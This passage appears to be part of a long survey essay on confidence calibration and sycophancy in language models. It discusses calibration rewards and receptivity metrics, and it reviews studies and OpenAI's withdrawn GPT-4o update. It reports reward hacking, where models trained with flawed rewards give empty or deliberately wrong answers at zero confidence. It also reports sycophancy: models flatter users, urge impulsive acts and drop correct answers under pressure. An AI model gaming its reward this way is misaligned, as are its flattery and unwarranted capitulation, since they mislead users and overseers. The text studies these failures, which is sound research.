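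Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model the penalty. Otherwise, the model has to guess how much risk the examiner will tolerate, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty. When the instructions state the confidence threshold *t*, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. They call this *behavioural calibration*. An examiner can check it by varying *t* and measuring how the rates of right and wrong answers change, without asking the model to state its confidence.

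*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, includes a test of models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Every model gave fewer wrong answers this way but also fewer right ones, so a developer who adopted the method would fall in a ranking by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues found that stating the scoring in the prompt can reverse this incentive. They concede that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

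### A reward for honest confidence

A threshold test records only whether a model's confidence is above or below one line. Damani and colleagues instead train a model to finish each answer with its confidence *q*, a number from 0 to 1. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward is correctness minus the squared error in the confidence:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A right answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with confidence 0.1 loses only 0.01.

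Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. The average squared error is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p* − 2*pq* + *q*². Subtracting this from the average correctness, *p*, gives

expected reward = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is the penalty for misstating one's confidence. It is zero only when *q* = *p*, so honest confidence is optimal and yields *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, a model that reports honestly does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Accuracy and honest confidence therefore don't conflict at the optimum, although a real training run may not reach it.

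This result is not obvious, because a reward for calibration alone would be a bad subset proxy. Without the first *c*, an honest model's expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*). This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and a certainly wrong answer is much easier to produce. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model that had already learned to answer well. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero.

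Adding a point for correctness doesn't rescue every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule, or *log loss*, gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. With the extra point for correctness, an honest model expects

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Under the logarithmic rule, an answer certain to be wrong scores 0 when given with confidence 0, while an honest coin flip scores 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model therefore scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer unless its chance of being right is above about 65%. To prevent this, the penalty for a right answer must never exceed the penalty for a wrong answer by more than the correctness bonus, at any honest confidence. Under the squared rule, this difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds the bonus of 1. Under the logarithmic rule, it grows without limit as *p* approaches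 zero, because a right answer given with very low confidence receives a huge penalty.

### Do models exploit the flaw?

Damani and colleagues found only partial evidence that log loss makes a model less accurate. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It learned to give an invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time when trained with log loss, whereas squared error led it to make real predictions and get 34% right. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, log loss lowered accuracy only slightly.

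Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, later found clear cases on ordinary datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. The table gives its accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions. The last column gives the chance of success below which the theory favours a deliberately wrong answer.

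| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Giving up pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | never |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | never |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 50% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 65% |

As the theory predicts, the losses are proportionally greatest on hard questions, where an honest attempt is most likely to have a negative expected reward, and greater for log loss than for doubled squared error. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. On one set of mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, but on another set they did little damage. Tan and colleagues don't know why the results differ. They suggest fixing log loss simply by giving it less weight and keeping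 stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1.

They call this behaviour hacking, but Kalai's exam also rewards replying "Unknown" when one's chance of being right is below 50%, if *t* = 0.5. The behaviour is a fault only if someone wants the uncertain guesses. Damani's reward keeps those guesses and attaches a low confidence score, which gives more information to a reader who looks at the score. Abstaining can also hinder training, because a model that stops attempting hard problems gets no chance to learn how to solve them. Damani and colleagues raise this concern about rewards for abstaining in general.

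Tan and colleagues prove that the two approaches belong to the same family. Suppose a model with stated confidence *q* enters every version of Kalai's exam whose threshold is below *q* and declines the rest. If the examiner weights the version with threshold *t* by 2(1 − *t*), a right answer earns a total of 2*q* − *q*², which equals 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong answer loses *q*², the same as Damani's rewards. Stating a confidence is therefore like answering many threshold questions at once, and a designer who cares more about some thresholds than others can change the weights. Tan and colleagues did this to build some rewards that penalize overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and others that penalize it less. The trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction.

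### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues' main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to work from incomplete evidence. They trained one version with the ordinary reward, which depends only on correctness, and another with their own reward. They then tested both on six datasets that neither had trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

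| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward removed nearly all the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ordinary training produced a calibration error of 0.37. A model that is right 63% of the time and gives every answer 100% confidence has exactly that error, and the ordinarily trained model came very close to doing this.

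The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that was right 62% of the time and always gave 62% as its confidence would score about 0.24, so more than four-fifths of the improvement could have come from lowering every confidence to the same figure. The rest comes from telling good answers from bad ones. The AUROC was 0.69, against 0.50 for ordinary training, so the confidence levels are informative, but many confident mistakes remain.

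Giving the same confidence for every answer would not explain the results on unfamiliar questions, because the right constant differs between datasets. Ordinary training made calibration on these questions worse than it was before training. The calibration reward roughly halved the original error to 0.21, which means that stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%.

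The improvement depends mainly on the reward. The model trained with the calibration reward also writes an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence, so the researchers tested the effect of the analysis separately. Asking the ordinarily trained model for such an analysis reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the model trained with the calibration reward to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the length of its answers by more than half. Part of the comparison is unavoidably uneven, because ordinary training never asks for a confidence and the researchers had to request one afterwards. A separate model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but this approach requires running a second large model.

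Results with other models were similar in direction but not always in size. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the HotpotQA error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. When the original model was trained on mathematics, its error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy.

Several papers from 2026 build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, which improved calibration on two of three unfamiliar datasets. On the third, SimpleQA, a competing method had a lower calibration error but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) replaces the single answer with a distribution over possible answers, which suits questions with several reasonable replies.

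### What the training instils

Because performance drops on unfamiliar questions, it is unclear what a model learns when it learns to state its confidence. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this by training each of ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the correct option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

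The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Yax and colleagues then compared the stated confidence with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is correct. It is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of about 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

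On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, trained confidence followed accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialities, its confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model often expressed high confidence on medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many of these questions.

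To check whether distance from the training data was responsible, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every dataset and measured how similar each test question was to the nearest training questions. The models' confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed consistency on questions far from it. Models whose confidence had followed accuracy on arithmetic switched to following consistency on medicine and academic subjects. Confidence also followed consistency earlier in training.

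Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can read its own consistency from its internal state on any question, but has to learn from examples where it tends to be wrong. Its internal state looks the same whether a firmly held belief is true or false. If so, training on more subjects would make its confidence track the truth in those subjects, but wouldn't give it a general ability to notice its confident errors. This is a plausible explanation for Damani's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, but their experiment doesn't establish it, because it used fairly small models that answered without reasoning and were trained with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

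Consistency is still useful because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent, but it can also be consistently wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a small study of two model families on 100 trivia questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) generated three extra answers to each question. All three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The models' stated confidence predicted correctness much better than agreement did, with an AUROC of about 0.95 compared with 0.78. However, stated confidence was somewhat unstable. When the researchers asked about the same answers in equivalent words, 4% to 9% of the confidences crossed a threshold of 0.8.

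These findings are a reason for caution about using agreement as the training target. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) rewards models for matching an uncertainty measure based on sampling, which gives a finer signal than a right-or-wrong check. But it makes agreement among samples a proxy for truth. The two are correlated, but the proxy fails when a model makes the same error every time, because the samples then agree on a wrong answer.

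### Whether released models have changed

These experiments show that developers can train for calibration. It is harder to find out whether they do so in the models they sell, but a comparison from OpenAI is encouraging. *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 and the newer model scores −4. Kalai and colleagues (2026) report that the newer model also scores higher when the prompt states the scoring. At least one developer was therefore willing to give up a little accuracy for a large reduction in errors.

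Public rankings have begun to reward this too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Besides accuracy, it reports a *hallucination rate*, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't get a question right. In the October version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 10% of the total weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination.

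The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set an accuracy record of 57% on the test, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Together these figures imply that out of every 100 questions, it got about 57 right and 38 wrong, and declined 5. Suppose a more cautious version also declined 7 of the questions it got right and 30 of those it got wrong. Its accuracy would fall to 50% and its hallucination rate to 16%. With the October weights, and if the index is a simple weighted average, the test's contribution to the model's index score would rise from about 6.3 points to 9.2.

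That difference is large enough to matter to a developer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 one point apart. This partly answers Kalai's complaint that hallucination tests rarely reach the leaderboards.

It is too early to say whether the incentive has worked. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but accuracy doesn't measure how often they declined when they didn't know. Artificial Analysis also revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting faulty ones, so comparing earlier scores with later ones would be misleading. Even a steady fall in the hallucination rate would show only that models decline more often instead of answering wrongly, not that the answers they give with 80% confidence are right 80% of the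 time.

### Claims without an answer key

All these methods need someone to know which answers are right. *Position* (2026) notes that a model has to get this information from outside because it cannot compute it. A weather forecast can be checked the next day. An agent that spends hours on a task also gets a result eventually, but according to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), existing calibration rewards score single answers and ignore whether a long task will succeed. Such cases are difficult mainly because the answer comes late. But no later event will settle why an empire fell or whether someone chose the right career, so a scoring rule has nothing to compare the confidence with.

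Long factual replies fall between these extremes. A biography may contain thirty claims, most of which can be checked with some effort. Tan and colleagues describe a method that has the model attach a confidence to each sentence, then scores that confidence against a judge's verdict on whether the sentence is correct. This extends calibration to ordinary writing, but the model learns to predict the judge's verdicts. If the judge shares the model's misconceptions, the model's confidence can match the verdicts perfectly and still be too high. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. Meyer and colleagues looked at 100 biographical claims and found that models' confidence differed only modestly between claims that sources supported and claims that sources contradicted.

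People usually express doubt with phrases like "probably" or "I may be misremembering", which have no exact numerical value. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) treats each phrase as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single number, which makes it possible to compute a calibration error for answers in words. Models that chose from a list of phrases were well calibrated on science exam questions but less so on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. We would expect this if the models' confidence depended on how consistently they give an answer, since they are likely to repeat popular misconceptions.

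A writer can also express uncertainty without hedging phrases such as "probably". Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out a doubtful detail, asking the user a question, or saying "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". The vaguer date is more likely to be true but less useful, so a score that counted only truth would favour ever vaguer answers. A good score would have to weigh how much the reader learns against the risk of error, and the right balance depends on why the reader asked and how they understand the words. If one patient takes "probably benign" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 95%, the same sentence can be well calibrated for one and overconfident for the other.

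## Receptivity to what others say

A patient who hears "probably benign" may point out a symptom that the doctor didn't know about, or may be frightened and keep insisting that it must be cancer. A receptive doctor listens either way but revises the diagnosis only if the patient has given a reason to.

The philosopher Michael Slote treats receptivity as a virtue. In *From enlightenment to receptivity*, Slote (2013) argues that Western philosophy has overvalued rational control and autonomy and neglected receptivity, on which caring and empathy depend. Stonestreet (2013) adds in a review of the book that Slote blames the Enlightenment's emphasis on reason for hiding the role of emotions in our values. Slote's idea is wider than the definition used here, because a person can be receptive to a friend's grief, for example, when there is no disagreement to settle.

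Receptivity is easy to confuse with agreement, politeness and obedience. A receptive person can follow an argument closely and still find a mistake in it. The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 1*, a blogger's notes on a talk by the philosopher Kathryn Norlock, retells a story about a professor who attacks a speaker at a conference and leaves, announcing "I do not care how you will reply". Thanking the speaker warmly before walking out would have made the professor more polite but no more receptive. Obedience changes what people do, but an employee can carry out an instruction and still think it is wrong.

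*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear. A sycophant may secretly disagree, but people who sincerely agree aren't always receptive either. In his blog post *responsiveness as a virtue*, Peter Levine imagines a deeply insecure person who comes to believe things just because others have said them. Levine doubts that this is responsiveness, and thinks that if it is, responsiveness is not a virtue.

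### Two advisers

Suppose a pliable adviser changes its mind 80% of the time when a client objects, whether the client gives a good reason or merely insists. A discerning adviser also changes its mind 80% of the time when given a good reason, but only 10% of the time when the client merely insists. If half of the objections come with good reasons, the pliable adviser gives way to 80% of them all and the discerning one to 45%, so a measure of agreement ranks the pliable adviser higher.

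Penalizing agreement doesn't help, because an adviser who never changes its mind would then score higher than both of them. An adviser who gives way to a random 45% of objections agrees as often as the discerning one, so any score based only on how often they agree will be the same for both. Client approval has the same defect if clients approve whenever they get their way.

A simple alternative is to subtract one rate from the other:

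receptivity = rate of change for good reasons − rate of change for mere insistence.

The discerning adviser scores 70 percentage points and the other three score zero. The two rates should still be reported separately, since an adviser who always accepts good reasons and gives way to insistence 30% of the time also scores 70. Which of these two advisers is better depends on how often clients insist without giving reasons and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Giving way to insistence should count against an adviser only when its original view was right. If a client asks "Are you sure?" and the adviser checks the sum again and finds an error, it should change its answer.

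Suppose that approval is rewarded, and that the discerning adviser earns the same extra reward for giving way to insistence as to good reasons. By the reweighting formula for training with a drift penalty, training then multiplies the odds of giving way by the same factor in both situations. The odds start at 4 to 1 for good reasons and 1 to 9 for insistence, which are rates of 80% and 10%. With a factor of 1.5, the rates become 86% and 14%, and the difference between them rises from 70 to 71 points. With a factor of 20, they become 99% and 69%, and the difference falls to 30. In this example, a little selection for approval does no harm, but a lot makes the adviser much less discerning.

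### How psychologists measure receptiveness

The Journalist's Resource describes an 18-question scale by the psychologists Julia Minson and Frances Chen that measures receptiveness by asking people about themselves. But people may not know how they come across, so *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) measures the language people use to show they are willing to engage with opposing views.

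The researchers began with human ratings of written replies to people who disagreed with the writer. The raters held the view that each reply opposed, according to *Conversational receptiveness*, by the training firm LifeLabs Learning. Gino, Minson and Yeomans explain in *The Right Way to Talk across Divides* that raters largely agreed about who seemed receptive but couldn't identify which words gave that impression. The researchers therefore trained an algorithm to predict the ratings from features of the text.

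A follow-up paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, lists the features and weights in an updated version:

| Feature | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "you are right" | 0.263 |
| Acknowledgement | "I understand" | 0.255 |
| Subjectivity | "in my opinion" | 0.047 |
| Hedging | "sometimes" | 0.037 |
| Positive emotion | "great" | 0.029 |
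| Giving reasons | "because" | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible" | −0.006 |
| Disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.023 |
| Limiting adverbs | "just", "simply" | −0.053 |
| Negation | "would not" | −0.071 |

The original measure predicted how others responded to people in a disagreement. When Yeomans and colleagues had government executives discuss contentious policies, their partners preferred the more receptive executives as teammates and advisers. The algorithm and the partners identified these executives, but the executives' self-ratings did not. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively at the start of a dispute received fewer personal attacks later. In an experiment, writers who followed a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm seemed more persuasive and more desirable to work with.

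### Receptive words without listening

Someone might be able to learn these wordings and use them without listening. People don't use them well by instinct, and slides from Harvard Kennedy School report that people told to sound receptive resort to politeness and formality. But the wordings are easy to teach, and LifeLabs Learning puts the training at five minutes.

In the DailyGood interview *How to Turn Down the Tension in a Conversation*, Minson calls "I hear you, but here is where I'm coming from" a bad acknowledgement because it doesn't show that the speaker heard. A good one restates the other person's concern. A restatement is harder to fake, but checking it requires comparing it with what the other person said. The documentation for the released software, *receptiveness*, lists only the text to be scored as input, so "I see your point, and you may be right" gets the same score whether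 it follows a sound proof or an insult.

The measure suits its original purpose of finding out how wording affects conflict. It would be a poor reward for a language model because it gives the most weight to agreement and slightly penalises explaining one's reasons. *Conversational Receptiveness*, a handout from Northwestern University, even advises people to limit their use of "because" and "therefore".

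Language models can concede in words without changing their answers. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its responses with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers.

### What happened when approval was the reward

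Research on sycophancy in language models grew quickly in 2023. That year, Laban and colleagues found that models changed 46% of their answers when simply asked "Are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants, and that both human raters and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. This made preference training an obvious possible cause.

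Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. Their three tests checked whether models abandoned correct answers, echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. By the end of this imitation stage, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

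Training didn't change every kind of sycophancy in the same direction. In SmolLM3, the smallest model, imitation training raised agreement with users' opinions from 71% to 92% but lowered the rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure from 66% to 53%. Training for approval is therefore not the only source of sycophancy, and it may be a minor one in these models. But this result depends on the preference data the models' developers chose, and a different approval signal could have a much larger effect.

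### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

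Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users also seemed to like the new model. OpenAI chose to rely on these results over the testers' impressions.

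The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI says it judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and usage patterns. A model trained partly on users' ratings should do well in a trial judged by such ratings, whether or not it has become more honest. Only evidence that did not depend on approval could be independent, and the testers' unease was the only such evidence that pointed to a problem.

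OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the damage the thumbs data caused. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people eventually regret following flattering advice, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone who never discovers that the advice was bad may remain satisfied.

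### Tests that count both errors

A test that counts only abandoned correct answers would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers. SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025) counted changes in both directions. According to *PARROT* (2025), models in SycEval changed their answers when challenged in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right.

Lee's experiment shows how much the result can depend on the test, since limiting Qwen3-4B to short replies mostly hid its ability to correct itself. When the model had at most 96 tokens (short fragments of text) to respond to the challenge, it abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%. The challenge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in the short version, though this could have been chance, and raised it by 5.7 points in the long one.

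Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The challenge then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is 76%, and the model started at 66%. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so the same habits that help on hard questions can hurt on easy ones.

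Models that seem to give in to please users are sometimes just unable to check the claim. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) describes 17,276 conversations in which users pushed eight models to accept a claim. On the harder logic puzzles, the models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. Two models were also tested at maximum reasoning effort, and neither conceded on these puzzles. The kind of pressure mattered much less. Simply repeating the claim worked 15% of the time, and fallacious arguments and emotional appeals worked slightly less often.

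Models also ignore valid corrections. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models retry each problem up to ten times. After each failure, a second model that had seen the correct answer explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. On competition mathematics, even the best models ended 15–25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models failed to use clear and accurate feedback, and the models' confidence did not explain this resistance.

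Those models are now fairly old, and newer evidence suggests that feedback helps a great deal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 70% of flawed responses without user feedback and 89% with it. A small model gained more from feedback, improving from 26% to 53%.

### Whether fixing one error causes the other

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the advisers' two rates in four small open models. If a model's first answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note containing evidence for the right one. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to 70.5% of the unsupported challenges and accepted 60.7% of the corrections. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives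 about −10 points. For Qwen3-8B the rates were 17.1% and 53.7%, a difference of about +37 points. These differences are approximate because the two rates come from different questions.

The models also accepted evidence less often when the user presented it as their own opinion. Llama-3.1's acceptance rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%, and the other three models' rates fell by more. A model can therefore give in too easily to pressure from a user and still give too little weight to that user's reasons.

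Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1 to resist pressure cut its rate of giving way by 33 points but also cut its acceptance of evidence by 54. On a set of mathematics problems, training it to accept evidence raised acceptance by 15 points but also raised its rate of giving way by 12. The trade-off was common but not universal. On questions about obscure facts, training the same model to resist pressure reduced giving way by 42 points and raised acceptance by 10. Training on both goals failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

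An earlier experiment had more success with joint training. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions, branching each conversation to see where different replies would lead. A reply scored points for giving a correct answer and for every correct answer it led to. They used these scores to choose preferred replies for training, with equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting persuasion. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs. The last column counts any failure to keep a correct answer as giving way.

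| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Difference between rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | +16 |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | +8 |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | −36 |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | +49 |

After training only to resist persuasion, this model almost stopped accepting right corrections. It also kept no more of its right answers, probably because it learned in some runs to refuse to answer. Balanced training improved both rates in the two Llama models. In Mistral-7B, it raised the share of right answers kept from 25% to 53% but lowered acceptance of corrections from 66% to 59%.

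Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of a balanced 8-billion-parameter model's choices almost entirely from how probable the model considered the two competing answers. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is a sensible way to settle trivia questions, but the analysis did not test whether a better argument was more likely to change the model's answer.

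Methods that adjust a model while it is answering show the same pattern. Lee found a direction in Qwen3-4B's internal activity associated with keeping an answer. When the model had no room to reason, strengthening this direction reduced how often it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced how often it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tried to avoid this by having the model mark which parts of the prompt were only pressure and which were information, then making it attend less to the pressure and more to the information. For Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the rate of following unsupported claims from 24.5% to 6.0% and raised the rate of using supplied information from 50.5% to 60.2%. An older method, rewriting the prompt to filter out opinions, lowered both rates, to 9.3% and 31.3%.

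He and colleagues also score models by subtracting one rate from the other, and call the result *selectivity*. But they deliberately supply false information in their test and count a model as correct when it follows that information. The test shows that a model can distinguish a document from an opinion, which is easier than distinguishing good evidence from bad.

We would expect this trade-off from methods that change a model's general willingness to revise its answers, because they raise or lower both rates together, as approval did for the discerning adviser. A method can reduce both errors when it helps the model tell the two situations apart, by marking the evidence, teaching the model from balanced examples or improving its ability to check claims.

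### Rewards for a whole conversation

Most training rewards score one reply at a time, so a model gains nothing from asking a question whose answer would improve its next reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply for its expected effect on the rest of the conversation. Another language model played a user with a hidden goal, such as a particular article they wanted to write. After each candidate reply, the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored the resulting conversation:

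reward = task success − cost of length + interactivity.

Task success measured how well the final product matched the user's goal. The length penalty rose with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. A language model scored interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. The ordinary model made several unwarranted assumptions and wrote a program immediately, while the trained model asked what the user needed. A judge that scored only the immediate reply rated the program higher, although it was wrong. The multi-turn reward was much higher for the questions because they led to working code.

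Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with either the trained model or one of two versions of the original Llama-3.1-8B. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original, and they spent 10.4% less time. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

Subtracting one rate from another also helps show whether a model asks questions when it should. On a separate test, the original model asked for clarification on 16% of ambiguous questions and 10% of clear ones, a difference of about 7 points. After training, it asked on 53% and 28%, a difference of 25 points. The model had become better at recognising ambiguity, although it also asked more unnecessary questions.

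CollabLLM rewards one part of receptivity, finding out what the other person wants. It does much less to teach a model when to change its mind, because the simulated user's goal defines success and giving the user what they want is nearly always right. Training for the rest of receptivity would require simulated users who are sometimes mistaken, with some giving good reasons for their objections and others only repeating them.

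## Depth of explanation and thought

A user who objects to an answer often wants to know the reason for it, and a model can give a true reason that explains very little. Here are two explanations of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain:

- *The pressure explanation.* Water boils when it is hot enough for its vapour to push back the air above it, and the air on a mountain pushes less.
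- *The altitude explanation.* Altitude has a well-known effect on boiling. At sea level, water boils at 100°C, but in Denver it boils at about 95°C and at the top of Everest at about 70°C. The higher the kitchen, the lower the boiling point, so mountain recipes give longer cooking times.

The altitude explanation is about twice as long as the pressure explanation and more detailed, but it is shallower because it describes the pattern without giving the reason for it. Difficulty doesn't add depth either. Rewriting the pressure explanation in terms of saturation vapour pressure would make it harder to read without explaining anything more. A deep explanation also doesn't have to be new, since physics teachers have given the pressure explanation for generations.

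### Questions about what would have been different

In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) give the philosophical account that comes closest to a measure of depth. They hold that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, and so lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". A deeper explanation lets them answer more of these questions correctly.

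One of their examples is a formula that predicts a plant's height from the total water and fertiliser it receives. The formula explains a little, because it gives the extra height that more water would have produced. But it fails if someone pours a whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would cover that case too, so it would be a deeper explanation.

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalisation can be deeper than another. Perhaps the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into a variable. Under Galileo's law, an object dropped near the ground falls 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds, or about 44 metres in three seconds. Newton's theory replaces the 4.9 with *GM*/2*R*², where *M* and *R* are the planet's mass and radius and *G* is a constant. For Mars this comes to about 1.9, so the object would fall only about 17 metres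 in the same time. Galileo's law can't be used to work this out because its 4.9 depends on the Earth's mass and radius, which the law leaves fixed.

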